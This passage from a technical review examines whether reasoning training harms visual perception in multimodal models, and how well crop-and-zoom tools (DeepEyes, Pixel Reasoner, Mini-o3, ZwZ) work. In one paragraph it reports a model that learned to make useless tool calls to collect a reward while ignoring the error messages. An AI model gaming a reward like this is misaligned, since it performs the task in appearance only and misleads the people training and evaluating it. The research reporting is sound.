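Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, found less favourable results for reasoning training. They compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they came from on five tests of hallucination, meaning statements about an image that the image doesn't support. All eight did worse than the originals, at both 3 and 7 billion parameters. In a separate comparison on four perception tests, scores fell less for models trained only with reinforcement learning than for those that were also fine-tuned on written solutions.

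Liu and colleagues then varied the length of the reasoning in five models. They capped the number of tokens, added "Wait" when the model stopped, or changed the model's internal vectors. For the last method, they averaged these vectors over long solutions and over short ones, took the difference, and added or subtracted a small multiple of it to make the model lengthen or shorten its reasoning.

As the reasoning grew longer, accuracy usually rose and then fell on both reasoning and perception tests. The best length tended to be shorter for perception. Removing the reasoning but keeping its empty structure also lowered scores on both, so some reasoning helped these models answer questions about what an image showed.

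Even the longest reasoning in the steering experiments was fairly short, at most 300 tokens on hallucination tests and 600 on reasoning tests. DeepMath's solutions average more than ten times that length, so we can't tell from these results where accuracy would peak for a model trained to write solutions that long.

#### What RH-AUC measures

Liu and colleagues introduced RH-AUC to describe the balance between reasoning and perception across different lengths. They run a model at several lengths and record its reasoning accuracy (R) and perception accuracy (H) at each. They rescale both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, sort the pairs by R, and calculate the area under the curve of H against R:

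RH-AUC = Σ (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ) × (Hᵢ₊₁ + Hᵢ) / 2

The table gives invented scores for one model.

| Length | R | H | Rescaled R | Rescaled H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 48 | 64 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Long | 50 | 56 | 1 | 0 |

The area is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.70. A high value means perception stays close to its own best over most of the range of reasoning scores.

The formula seems to rescale each model's scores separately. If so, a second model whose scores were all 20 points lower would also get 0.70, and RH-AUC can't show which model perceives images more accurately. The published results fit this reading. On RH-Bench, Liu and colleagues' set of 1,000 questions, ThinkLite-VL-7B had the highest perception accuracy of nine models (63.3%) but an RH-AUC of only 0.52. Ocean-R1-3B had a slightly higher RH-AUC (0.53) with a perception accuracy of 52.8%.

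Liu and colleagues also report that training with reinforcement learning alone gives a better balance than fine-tuning first. The six models trained with reinforcement learning alone average 0.54, and the models fine-tuned first average 0.49, but there are only three models in the second group, and the training data also differed.

### Right answers that models later lost

Tian and colleagues made three open 7-billion-parameter models (R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1) answer at intermediate points in their reasoning, such as the end of a sentence, to see when they went wrong. Two of their tests, MathVerse and LogicVista, emphasise reasoning, while MMStar and HallusionBench depend more on seeing details correctly.

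Accuracy rose early in the reasoning on all four tests, then levelled off or fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench it ended more than 2 points below its peak, which cancelled most of the benefit of reasoning.

They also used GPT-5 to sort the errors Vision-R1 made with full reasoning. It classed 55.23% as perception errors, such as misreading a chart, 33.05% as logic errors, and the remaining 12% or so as knowledge errors. Perception errors made up a larger share on the two vision-heavy tests.

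These shares describe one model on four tests, and a second model classified the errors from the written solutions. A solution with the wrong number of objects counts as a perception error even if the model first perceived the right number and then lost track of it. The shares also can't show whether reasoning training made perception worse. If training removes many logic errors, perception errors will make up a larger share of those left even if their number stays the same.

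Vision-R1 made some of its perception errors after it could already have given the right answer. Tian and colleagues put these recoverable errors at 32.35%, but it's unclear what this is a percentage of. They describe it as a share of the perception errors, yet their introduction says that most perception errors were recoverable. That would be true if 32.35% were a share of all errors, because the recoverable errors would then make up about 59% of the perception errors.

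In either case, the figure overstates the harm. An error counts as recoverable if the model gives the right answer at any earlier stopping point, so when an unsure model changes its guess several times, its final error will often count. Tian and colleagues call the measure loose. It also leaves out answers that started wrong and ended right. The fall in accuracy after the peak reflects both kinds of change and was only a few points.

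### Falling attention to the image

All three research groups that looked inside reasoning models found that attention to the visual tokens was low or fell as the text grew longer. Liu and colleagues found that a reasoning model paid less attention to the image than its non-reasoning counterpart, and less still when made to write more. Tian and colleagues saw the share of attention on the image fall almost to zero in a MathVerse solution by Vision-R1, and call this "visual forgetting". In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that attention shifted similarly from visual tokens to reasoning tokens in Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, another open model.

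Some decline in attention to the image is inevitable, because the model divides a fixed total of attention among all the tokens so far. Suppose an image takes up 1,000 tokens and the question 100. If the model attends to every token equally, the image gets 91% of the attention at the start but 48% after the model writes 1,000 tokens. A model may also need the image less after writing down what the image shows. The decline therefore proves neglect only if directing the model back to the image improves its answers.

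Tian and colleagues tested this by inserting either the image again or a sentence such as "I have to look back" at four points in the reasoning. Both sharply increased attention to the image. Inserting the image raised average accuracy by around 1.5 points, and the table shows the gains for two models on individual tests.

| Test | VLAA-Thinker | Vision-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| WeMath | 41.5 → 42.3 | 41.6 → 42.5 |
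| Geometry3k | 50.6 → 51.1 | 49.0 → 50.5 |
| MMStar | 49.7 → 52.9 | 61.4 → 62.1 |
| HallusionBench | 54.7 → 56.2 | 49.5 → 51.8 |

The repeated image contains no new detail, so the models must have made better use of the detail they already had. This is the best evidence that forgetting reduces accuracy. But the gains are small for a model whose errors are mostly perceptual, so forgetting probably explains only a minority of those errors. The added sentence helped less, by 0.1 to 1.4 points.

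#### Rewarding perception during training

Tian and colleagues also changed the reward to encourage the model to keep track of the image. GPT-5 wrote true and false statements about each training image without seeing the question. At 20 random points in each solution, the model had to judge whether one of these statements was true. Correct judgments earned a small bonus, with more weight on later points, but only if the final answer was also right. This condition stops the model from earning the bonus with short, useless reasoning.

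The resulting model, VAPO-Thinker-7B, averaged 51.1% on six mathematics tests and 63.1% on four general ones, compared with 49.1% and 59.9% for Vision-R1. Its accuracy also kept rising to the end of its reasoning. Vision-R1 had different training data, however, which may explain some of the difference. In a better-controlled experiment, Tian and colleagues varied the number of checks, starting from none, which is ordinary GRPO. Accuracy rose with the number of checks and levelled off at about 20. The late decline therefore seems to depend on what training rewards, and isn't inevitable when models reason at length.

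#### Visual and verbal reflection

Jin and colleagues studied models' written reasoning rather than their attention. They divided each solution into ten equal parts and used GPT-4.1 to mark visual reflection, where the model reconsiders what it saw ("Maybe I misinterpreted the object in the picture"), and verbal reflection, where it reconsiders its reasoning. Reasoning models did more of both than ordinary models. Verbal reflection peaked around the middle of a solution, while visual reflection declined steadily from the beginning.

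A careful person might show the same pattern, checking the diagram first and the algebra later. The models' response to damaged pictures is more worrying. When Jin and colleagues hid essential details behind a mosaic, the models expressed more doubt of both kinds but still seldom declined to answer. They seemed to write about looking again without acting on the result.

### Where step-by-step reasoning helps

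Whether longer verbal reasoning helps more than it hurts depends heavily on the task. Jin and colleagues tested 14 non-reasoning models and 8 reasoning models on 12 kinds of task, six mainly perceptual and six that require more reasoning. They first asked the non-reasoning models to answer directly or reason step by step.

On average, step-by-step reasoning raised scores by 6.1 points in mathematics, 2.9 in science and 4.9 on questions about several images. It lowered them by 4.6 points on locating a described object, 4.8 on counting objects and 3.3 on questions that combine a picture with general knowledge. On logic and algorithm puzzles, larger models tended to benefit and smaller ones often did worse.

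The result for several images resembles that of the transcribe-then-solve control. Models tended to describe each picture and then reason from their descriptions. This works when a few words capture what matters, but less well when the exact position of an object matters.

Jin and colleagues compared six reasoning models, five open and one commercial, with their original versions. The open models improved only slightly on average, perhaps because their training consisted mainly of mathematics. The commercial model, Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking, improved across the reasoning tasks, gaining 24.7 points on algorithm puzzles.

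They also split mathematics and logic problems into steps that require the image and steps that don't. Models scored about 20 points lower on the visual steps, and their scores on those steps correlated more closely with success on the whole problem. However, some visual steps, such as deciding whether two shapes are similar, require reasoning as well as perception.

The same difference in definition affects their analysis of errors. They attribute more than 80% of the errors in logic problems to faulty reasoning about visual information. Tian and colleagues would have had to classify such errors as either perception or logic errors, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable.

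### How far the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies make different comparisons. Chung and colleagues compare models before and after training, while Tian and colleagues compare earlier and later points in the same solution. Jin and colleagues' task results mostly compare direct answers with step-by-step ones from the same model. Training could improve a model's perception overall even if the model still does best when it stops reasoning early.

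Liu and colleagues also compare models before and after training, so their conclusion conflicts with that of Chung and colleagues. Both groups tested descendants of Qwen2.5-VL, but on different tasks. Facts in a geometry diagram constrain each other, so a model can often correct a misreading by reasoning. It has fewer such constraints to use when counting people in a photograph. The two groups agree about R1-OneVision, which had multimodal fine-tuning. It had the lowest perception accuracy of the six 7-billion-parameter models on RH-Bench, and its perception on MathLens was about the same after training as before.

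The original model doesn't always do better on photographs, though. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought*, tested several reasoning models on high-resolution images in which the answer may depend on a tiny detail. All three 7-billion-parameter reasoning models they tested on these images matched or beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B on all four perception tests. Most of their results therefore differ from their statement that text-based reasoning models often lose perceptual ability. The clearest loss was in FAST-3B, which scored below its original model on all four tests. However, Chen and colleagues measured the original model themselves but took FAST-3B's scores on three of the tests from earlier publications.

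The next table shows how three reasoning models differ from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percentage points. The MathLens results come from Chung and colleagues, the next two rows from Tian and colleagues, and the last four from Chen and colleagues.

| Test | Vision-R1 | R1-OneVision | VLAA-Thinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathLens probes | +4.4 | +0.6 | – |
| MMStar | +6.5 | −0.8 | −5.2 |
| HallusionBench | −0.5 | +2.5 | +4.7 |
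| V* | +4.2 | – | – |
| HR-Bench 4K | +7.2 | – | – |
| HR-Bench 8K | +5.9 | – | – |
| MME-Lite | +6.6 | – | – |

Reasoning training does not affect perception uniformly, even among models built from the same starting model. Vision-R1 gained on every test but one, although most of its errors on Tian and colleagues' tests were perceptual. VLAA-Thinker gained almost 5 points on HallusionBench and lost slightly more than that on MMStar. Some of the MMStar and HallusionBench scores come from other publications, so differences of a point or two mean little.

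### Small open models and frontier systems

The evidence of harm comes mainly from small models. Liu and colleagues tested only models based on Qwen2.5-VL with 3 or 7 billion parameters, and Tian and colleagues analyzed errors and attention in 7-billion-parameter models. On RH-Bench, the 7B models held up better than the 3B ones as their reasoning grew longer, and Jin and colleagues found that larger models benefited more on some puzzles. The losses might therefore shrink with scale, but these results don't establish what happens in frontier systems.

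Chung and colleagues also tested two commercial models with reasoning mode off and on. This comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning than comparing separately trained models does. The probe column is again an unweighted average over the ten kinds of fact.

| Model | Reasoning mode | Text | Diagram | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Off | 75.1 | 61.2 | 85.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | On | 84.1 | 64.4 | 89.9 |
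| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 79.9 | 69.2 | 93.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 82.3 | 72.7 | 95.0 |

Longer reasoning didn't lower the average perception scores of Claude 4 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Claude's accuracy at recognising points on a common circle fell from 95.0% to 89.4%. The gains on diagrams were only 3 to 4 points. In the ConceptARC tests, more reasoning effort helped o3 with images only when it could run code. Both Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash date from 2025, and in geometry reasoning can make up for poor perception. A stricter test would switch reasoning on and off in a current model and ask it to count or locate objects in photographs, where step-by-step answers hurt performance most in Jin and colleagues' experiments.

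## Models that crop, zoom and look again, from 2025

The reasoning models in the last section encoded an image only once, then wrote more text about it. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which can go back to the original image and crop or enlarge part of it while they reason. Researchers soon trained open models to do the same. These models score much higher on tests of fine visual detail, but such tests seldom have a text version, so they don't measure the image-text gap.

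### How re-inspection works

The model starts with the question and the whole image, like any other multimodal model. It writes some reasoning, for example that a sign is too small to read, and then a tool call with the coordinates of a rectangle. Ordinary software cuts that rectangle out of the image and enlarges it if necessary. The vision encoder turns the crop into new visual tokens, which join the sequence after everything the model has written so far. The model then continues reasoning with both views, and either crops again or answers. It must stop if it reaches a limit on turns or total length.

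In *Mini-o3* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2026), each call also specifies whether to crop the original picture or an earlier crop. The model can therefore zoom in stages, or return to the original after looking in the wrong place. Some models write code instead of coordinates, as o3 did with Python in the ConceptARC tests.

Cropping helps mainly because models often shrink large images before encoding them. Suppose a photograph is 4,000 pixels wide and contains a sign 40 pixels wide. When the photograph is scaled down to a width of 1,000, the sign is 10 pixels wide, too small for any lettering to be legible. If the model instead crops a region 800 pixels wide around the sign and the software scales the crop to 1,000, the sign is 50 pixels wide. All the detail in the crop was already in the original photograph, but most of it was lost in the shrunken copy.

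The benefit is smaller for a model that accepts larger images, because at full size the sign would have been 40 pixels wide from the beginning. But large images take up many tokens, which leaves less room for crops. Mini-o3's starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accepts about 12 million pixels per image by default, and Lai and colleagues cut this to 2 million so that more turns would fit. At that limit, a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels would shrink to about 1,630 pixels wide, and the sign to 16.

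It also has to choose its first crop from that worse view, in which the target may be barely visible.

### The V* search method

Before models learned to crop images themselves, Wu and Xie (2023) wrote a search procedure for them in _V*_. They attributed the need for search to the frozen CLIP encoders of the time, which took in images only 224 or 336 pixels wide. Their system, SEAL, pairs a LLaVA-style model that answers questions with a second model that searches the image.

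The first model checks whether the whole image is enough to answer the question. If it isn't, the model lists the objects it needs. The second model tries to locate each object directly, and if its confidence is low, it produces a heat map of likely places. When the map has no clear peak, the system prompts the model for where such an object would usually be and makes a new map from the reply. The system then divides the image into parts, searches the most promising one first, and repeats the process until it finds the object or the parts become too small. The first model receives the crops with their coordinates and answers the question.

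Wu and Xie also built a benchmark, usually called V* as well. It has 191 photographs averaging 2,246 by 1,582 pixels, with one question each. Of the questions, 115 are about an attribute of an object, such as its colour or material, and 76 are about the relative positions of two objects.

| System | V* accuracy |
|---|---|
| Humans | 99.0 |
| SEAL with search | 75.4 |
| GPT-4V | 55.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 48.7 |
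| SEAL's answering model without search | 45.0 |
| Guessing | 36.0 |

The version without search had the same structure and training data, so the 30-point difference is good evidence that the search helped. When Wu and Xie replaced the search with standard object detectors, accuracy was only 62% to 63%. The language model had just 7 billion parameters, yet with search it did far better than GPT-4V, so the main obstacle on these questions was seeing the detail.

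But SEAL had an unusually large amount of detail to recover. Its encoder took images 224 pixels wide, so an average photograph in the benchmark shrank to a tenth of its width. Newer encoders lose less detail, so search should help them less.

### OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini

According to OpenAI's launch post, *Thinking with images* (2025), the two models can crop, zoom into and rotate an image as part of their reasoning, without a separate vision model like the one in SEAL. For instance, a model could rotate an upside-down photo of a page before reading it.

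OpenAI reports 95.7% accuracy on V* and describes the benchmark as largely solved. That is about eight wrong answers out of 191, compared with two for humans, so later models have little room to show an improvement.

OpenAI credits reasoning with images for significant gains on every perception benchmark it tried, including chart reading. The post presents the results as an improvement over the company's earlier models, but o3 differs from those in more than its image tools. OpenAI also trained it to reason for longer, and ran all the models at high reasoning effort. o3 scored 95.7% with the tools available, so that result can't show how much lower it would have scored without them.

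The post also lists some weaknesses. The models sometimes make redundant tool calls, and they may try different approaches on repeated attempts at the same problem, some of which fail. They can also misread an image after a correct tool call. Enlarging the right part of an image gives the encoder more detail, but the model still has to interpret that detail.

Other developers have adopted the approach. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the makers of Qwen3-VL and GLM-5V-Turbo trained them to use zoom and crop tools.

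### Getting a model to use the tool

OpenAI didn't disclose how it trained o3, so other researchers had to find their own methods. Much of this work starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. *LogT (2026)* compares five open models trained to zoom, and all five were built from it.

Simply offering the tool to Qwen2.5-VL-7B makes it worse. Shao and colleagues found that it scored 80.6% on V* when it answered directly and 62.8% with tool calls. Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically fix this. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Pixel Reasoner* that a model which used visual operations in about 55% of its answers had stopped using them altogether after 240 training steps. They call this a "learning trap". The model abandons the tool before learning to use it, because its early crops often fail and earn less reward than plain text reasoning, and many training questions don't need a crop anyway.

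#### Examples or selected questions

Su and colleagues started by training the model on example solutions. They used GPT-4o to help write 5,500 that include visual operations, and added 2,000 that use only text for questions that don't need a closer look. Each visual solution describes the whole image, zooms in on the relevant detail, describes that, and answers. Some include a zoom into the wrong place, followed by a correction. They excluded the wrong tool calls from the training signal so that the model would learn to recover from a mistake without learning to make it.

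A model trained without the correction examples made more and more failed tool calls during reinforcement learning, then ignored the error messages and answered from text. It had learned to make calls that earned the reward for using the tool but didn't help it answer.

Lai and colleagues wrote only six examples by hand and prompted an existing model to imitate them on new questions. They kept the roughly 6,000 solutions that ended in a correct answer. When they tried reinforcement learning without this stage, the model gave short answers and took few turns.

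*DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used no examples and relied instead on carefully chosen training questions. It combined the V* training data with charts and difficult reasoning problems, and removed every question that Qwen2.5-VL-7B always got right or always got wrong. For the fine-detail questions, it also kept only those that the model could solve when given the correct region. A crop that happened to land on the correct region early in training was then likely to lead to a right answer, and so to a reward.

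For about the first 20 of its 80 training steps, the DeepEyes model cropped often but in the wrong places. Its crops then became more accurate and even more frequent. After step 45, it cropped less often but stayed accurate.

#### Rewards for cropping

Both DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner pay the model a bonus for using the tool, but on different terms. In DeepEyes the reward is

reward = accuracy + format + tool bonus

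and the model earns the tool bonus only if its answer is right and it cropped at least once. Without a bonus, the model soon stopped cropping. When the bonus didn't depend on a right answer, the model kept cropping a little but never increased its use of the tool, and it scored 87.4% on V*, compared with 90.1% under the conditional bonus.

Pixel Reasoner's bonus doesn't require a right answer. It depends instead on how rarely the model has been using visual operations on that question:

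bonus = α × max(H − rate, 0)

The rate is the share of the model's answers to the question that use a visual operation, H is a target for that share, and α sets the size of the bonus. Suppose α is 0.5, H is 0.3, and one of eight answers uses a zoom. The rate is 0.125, so that answer earns a bonus of about 0.09, on top of 1 if it is correct. If three of the eight answers use a zoom, the rate is 0.375, which is above the target, and the bonus disappears. Answers that use more than a set number of operations receive a separate penalty.

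Neither scheme checks whether the model used what it saw in the crop. A model that already knows the answer can make a pointless crop and still earn the DeepEyes bonus. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to the tool raises the scores of DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and a third open model by at most 3 points.

#### Allowing longer searches

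DeepEyes averages only about one crop per question on HR-Bench 4K, a test that uses very large photographs. Lai and colleagues wanted a model that would keep searching after a failed attempt, so they built VisualProbe, a set of 4,000 training and 500 test questions about small objects in high-resolution images full of distractions.

To save time, Lai and colleagues limited the model to six turns during training, and at the start more than 20% of answers ran out of turns. Ordinary GRPO gives these unfinished answers a reward of zero, the same as wrong answers. They would usually get a negative advantage, and the model would learn to answer sooner. Lai and colleagues therefore set the advantage of unfinished answers to zero, so that training neither rewards nor punishes them.

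As a result, the model could search for longer in testing than it had in training. Its accuracy on the hardest VisualProbe questions kept rising as the testing limit went from 4 turns to 32. About 14% of its correct answers to these questions took eight turns or more, compared with 1% for a version trained without the change. Raising the training limit to 16 turns gave almost the same accuracy but lengthened training from about three days to ten.

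### Reported gains

The table shows each model's accuracy next to that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each model's developers reported both figures. HR-Bench has a 4K and an 8K version, named after the size of the images. Su and colleagues didn't report HR-Bench scores.

| Model | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Reasoner | 70.4 → 84.3 | – | – |
| DeepEyes | 71.2 → 90.1 | 68.8 → 75.1 | 65.3 → 72.6 |
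| Mini-o3 | 75.5 → 88.2 | 68.2 → 77.5 | 62.7 → 73.3 |

Mini-o3's lead is larger on VisualProbe's hard questions, where it scored 48.0%, compared with 35.1% for DeepEyes and 23.9% for the starting model. But only Mini-o3 was trained on VisualProbe's training questions, which may explain part of that lead.

The gain on V* depends heavily on who ran the test. The next table lists the V* scores that five research groups reported for the same models.

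| Scores given by | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Pixel Reasoner | DeepEyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | 70.4 | 84.3 | – |
| Zheng and colleagues | 71.2 | 80.6 | 90.1 |
| Lai and colleagues | 75.5 | 86.3 | 83.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 78.5 | – | – |
| Shao and colleagues | 80.6 | – | – |

DeepEyes gained 18.9 points according to its developers but 7.8 according to Lai and colleagues, who also rank it below Pixel Reasoner. Chance accounts for some of the spread, since the standard error of a score near 85 on 191 questions is about 2.6 points. Lai and colleagues reduced randomness in the models' answers by averaging 32 attempts per question. Differences in prompts and image size may explain much of the rest. The starting model's score varies by 10 points, almost as much as the whole gain reported for Mini-o3, so comparisons are only meaningful when one group has tested both models the same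 way.

#### Training without zooming

The developers' own control experiments also cast doubt on these gains. Zheng and colleagues trained a second model on the same data with text reasoning only.

| Version | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| Trained with text reasoning only | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 |
| DeepEyes, trained to crop | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

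Zheng and colleagues state that DeepEyes did better than the text-only version on all three benchmarks, but their table shows it 0.3 points behind on HR-Bench 4K. On V*, training without cropping accounted for 17.3 points of the 18.9-point gain, and the remaining 1.6 points amount to three questions. The V* training data cover the same two kinds of question as the benchmark, attributes and positions, which may be why training without cropping helped so much.

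On the 8K images, by contrast, DeepEyes scored almost 12 points higher than the text-only version, as one would expect if cropping matters most when the image has to shrink the most. But part of that lead exists because the text-only version fell below the starting model, and it's unclear why the same training would help with 4K images and hurt with 8K ones.

Pixel Reasoner's results are similar. Two versions that had stopped using visual operations by the end of training still scored 81.1% and 81.7% on V*. The full model scored 84.3%, which is only five or six more questions correct. The difference was about the same in percentage points on InfographicVQA, a test on posters that mix text and charts, where the full model scored 84.0% and the other two 80.7% and 81.2%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had also scored 80.7% on that test, so nearly all of the improvement there depended on training the model to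 keep using visual operations.

Using a larger model can also provide much of the improvement that a small model gets from learning to crop. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 87.9% on V* without being trained to crop, 2.2 points below the 7-billion-parameter DeepEyes, which was. The same training raised the larger model's score to 93.3%.

Zheng and colleagues also gave DeepEyes a second tool without further training. They randomly rotated the images in a text-reading part of HR-Bench 8K and told the model in the prompt that it could now rotate images as well as crop them. Its accuracy rose from 80.1% to 83.6%, while its V* score didn't change. The tool clearly helped here, because only the prompt and the available tools had changed, and the images had a fault that the new tool could correct.

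### Why these scores don't measure the image-text gap

A V* question might ask for the colour of a motorcyclist's helmet. A text version would have to state the colour, which gives away the answer, or leave it out, which makes the question unanswerable. If the text stated the colour, a model would score close to 100%, so the gap between its text and image scores would be roughly the share of image questions it got wrong. The same applies to most questions about small details in photographs. A higher score on these questions is evidence of better perception, or at least of better answers to perceptual questions, but it doesn't show whether a model can now solve a geometry problem or follow a chess position as well from a picture as from text.

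MathVerse does have text versions of its problems. DeepEyes improved only from 45.6% to 47.3% on the benchmark, and Zheng and colleagues don't give matching scores for the text-only problems, so the change in the gap is unknown. When they raised the share of difficult reasoning problems in the training data from 23% to 42%, the score rose to 51.8%. Adding reasoning problems therefore helped more than the original training had. Zooming may have had little to do with either gain, since geometry diagrams are usually simple line drawings with few tiny details for a crop to recover.

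Sheet music would be a better test of whether zooming affects the gap, because the models tested on SEAM did far worse with small pictures of it than with text notation. Zooming in on those pictures couldn't restore detail lost when they were drawn, but it would spread each bar over more visual tokens. If researchers also drew the music at a higher resolution, they could compare one model's accuracy on text and on images, with and without the zoom tool.

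The ConceptARC tests similarly compared o3 with and without Python, but converting a picture with code differs from looking at it again.

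## Tests of what cropping and zooming contributes, 2026

Control experiments on DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner had suggested that the same training without cropping would have produced much of their improvement. In 2026 several research groups tested this more directly by comparing models with and without the cropping tool throughout training, replacing the returned crops with irrelevant ones, and training models to work without crops. In most of these tests, the larger part of the improvement didn't depend on the tool. The exceptions show that the result depends on the model and the training questions.

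### Splitting a gain into parts

Ma and colleagues tracked tool-free and tool-available accuracy throughout training. The tool's net effect at any stage is the second score minus the first, so over the course of training,

change in tool-available accuracy = change in tool-free accuracy + change in the tool's net effect

Suppose tool-free accuracy rises from 60 to 72 and tool-available accuracy from 62 to 76. The tool's net effect grows from 2 points to 4, which accounts for 2 of the 14 points gained with the tool available. Ma and colleagues call the other 12, which also appear without the tool, the "intrinsic" part of the gain.

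The net effect can hide larger changes in opposite directions, so they divide it into two gains and two harms. A gain is a question the model gets wrong without the tool and right when the tool is available, and a harm is the reverse. Each is split by whether the model calls the tool. Answers can change without a call because making the tool available adds its description, the schema, to the prompt. The next table continues the invented case with 100 questions.

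| Term | Without the tool | With the tool available | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call gain | Wrong | Right, after a call | 8 | 6 |
| Schema gain | Wrong | Right, with no call | 2 | 1 |
| Call harm | Right | Wrong, after a call | 5 | 2 |
| Schema harm | Right | Wrong, with no call | 3 | 1 |
| Net effect | | | 2 | 4 |

Here the tool's net effect doubles even though the gains fall from 10 to 7, because the harms fall from 8 to 3.

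Each term is the product of three rates. After training, the model fails 28 of the 100 questions without the tool. If it calls the tool on 14 of those and gets 6 right, the call gain is 0.28 × 14/28 × 6/14, or 0.06. The three rates show whether a change in call gain comes from having fewer failures to correct, calling the tool more or less often, or using the crops better.

Ma and colleagues also summarise the whole of training in one number, the tool contribution ratio. They plot the change in tool-free accuracy and the change in the tool's net effect against training time, and take the area under each curve, counting falls as positive:

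ratio = area for the tool's net effect / (area for tool-free accuracy + area for the tool's net effect)

If both changes in the example had grown steadily, the ratio would be 2 / (12 + 2), or about 0.14. It would be the same if the tool's net effect had fallen by 2 points, so the ratio measures how much the effect changed, not how much the tool helped.

### What training changed in two Qwen models

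Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no earlier training with a crop tool, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which its developers had already trained to use one. They trained both on about 15,000 questions, mostly about high-resolution images, and rewarded only correct answers. They tested 21 checkpoints (the starting model and 20 saved copies) on V\*, the two versions of HR-Bench and the three difficulty levels of VisualProbe. The table gives average accuracy over these six benchmarks.

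| Model | Measure | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Tool-free | 48.4 | 63.4 | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Tool-available | 41.9 | 65.4 | +23.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Tool's net effect | −6.4 | +2.0 | +8.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Tool-free | 53.0 | 69.3 | +16.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Tool-available | 61.2 | 74.2 | +13.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Tool's net effect | +8.3 | +4.9 | −3.3 |

The tool contribution ratio was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL, so Ma and colleagues conclude that more than 70% of the progress was intrinsic. Based on the start and end scores, the change in the tool's effect accounts for 36% of Qwen2.5-VL's gain with the tool available, but about three quarters of that change only undid the tool's initial harm to accuracy. For Qwen3-VL, by contrast, the tool's effect shrank during training, though the tool still raised accuracy by almost 5 points at the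 end.

The following rates show why Ma and colleagues describe the training as harm reduction. They cover only questions where the model called the tool.

| Model | Tool-free failures corrected, start → end | Tool-free successes lost, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.7% → 13.2% | 39.8% → 4.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.1% → 36.6% | 15.7% → 6.8% |

Both models became much less likely to turn a correct answer into a wrong one by calling the tool, but little or no better at using it to correct a wrong answer. The correction rate is hard to interpret because the questions a model still fails late in training are harder than those it failed earlier. Ma and colleagues therefore also tracked the questions each model had failed at the start. The models answered substantially more of these correctly after calling the tool, but by then they could answer many of them without it. They improved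 little on the questions they still couldn't answer without the tool.

Some of the gains and harms may not come from the crops, since any change to a prompt alters some answers. Describing the tool while forbidding its use lowered accuracy by 5.8 points for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 points for the untrained Qwen3-VL.

Ma and colleagues also examined the failures that remained after training. On three of the benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL failed 370 questions without the tool, both before and after training, and still failed them with the tool available. It didn't call the tool on 271 of these. The researchers sampled 100 of those 271 and judged that it should have called the tool on 82. On the 99 questions where it did call the tool, the crop missed the right region in 52, showed enough to answer in 37, and showed a target that was still hard to make out in 10. The model therefore failed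 more often by not cropping when it should have, or by cropping the wrong region, than by misreading a good crop.

### Training without the tool

Practice with crops may have improved accuracy without the tool, in which case part of the "intrinsic" gain would come from the tool. Ma and colleagues tested this by training both models without the tool on the same questions for the same number of steps. Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4%, compared with 63.6% for the version trained with the tool but tested without it. Qwen3-VL scored 67.8%, compared with 68.1%. (These tool-free scores come from a separate comparison and differ slightly from those in the first results table.) Practice with crops therefore seems to have added little to tool-free accuracy.

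Zhao and colleagues found much the same with another training method. On HR-Bench 8K, their model trained with the tool scored 71.5% when tested without it, and a version trained without the tool scored 70.6%.

By the end of training, the Qwen2.5-VL control, trained without a tool, scored within 1 point of the tool-trained version using its tool. The Qwen3-VL control scored about 6 points below its tool-trained version.

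#### Learning from crops, then answering in one look

In *Zooming without Zooming* (February 2026), Wei, He and colleagues went further and used crops only to make training data, a method they call region-to-image distillation.

Software finds objects in a large image and crops out regions that each cover less than about a tenth of it. Large models, including Qwen3-VL-235B, write questions that can be answered from a crop alone, then answer each question several times. The researchers keep a question only if the answers largely agree. They attach it to the full image and draw a box around the region so that "the sign", for example, can't mean a different sign. They remove the easiest questions and use reinforcement learning to train a smaller model to answer the rest from the full image. In testing, the model gets the full image without a box or a crop.

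The resulting models are called ZwZ. The table compares them with models that share their starting points.

| Model | Uses tool | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | MME-RealWorld | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | 78.5 | 71.6 | 67.9 | 60.8 | 69.7 |
| DeepEyes | Yes | 85.6 | 75.1 | 72.6 | 64.1 | 74.4 |
| Mini-o3 | Yes | 88.2 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 65.5 | 76.1 |
| ZwZ-7B | No | 88.5 | 75.4 | 73.3 | 66.2 | 75.9 |
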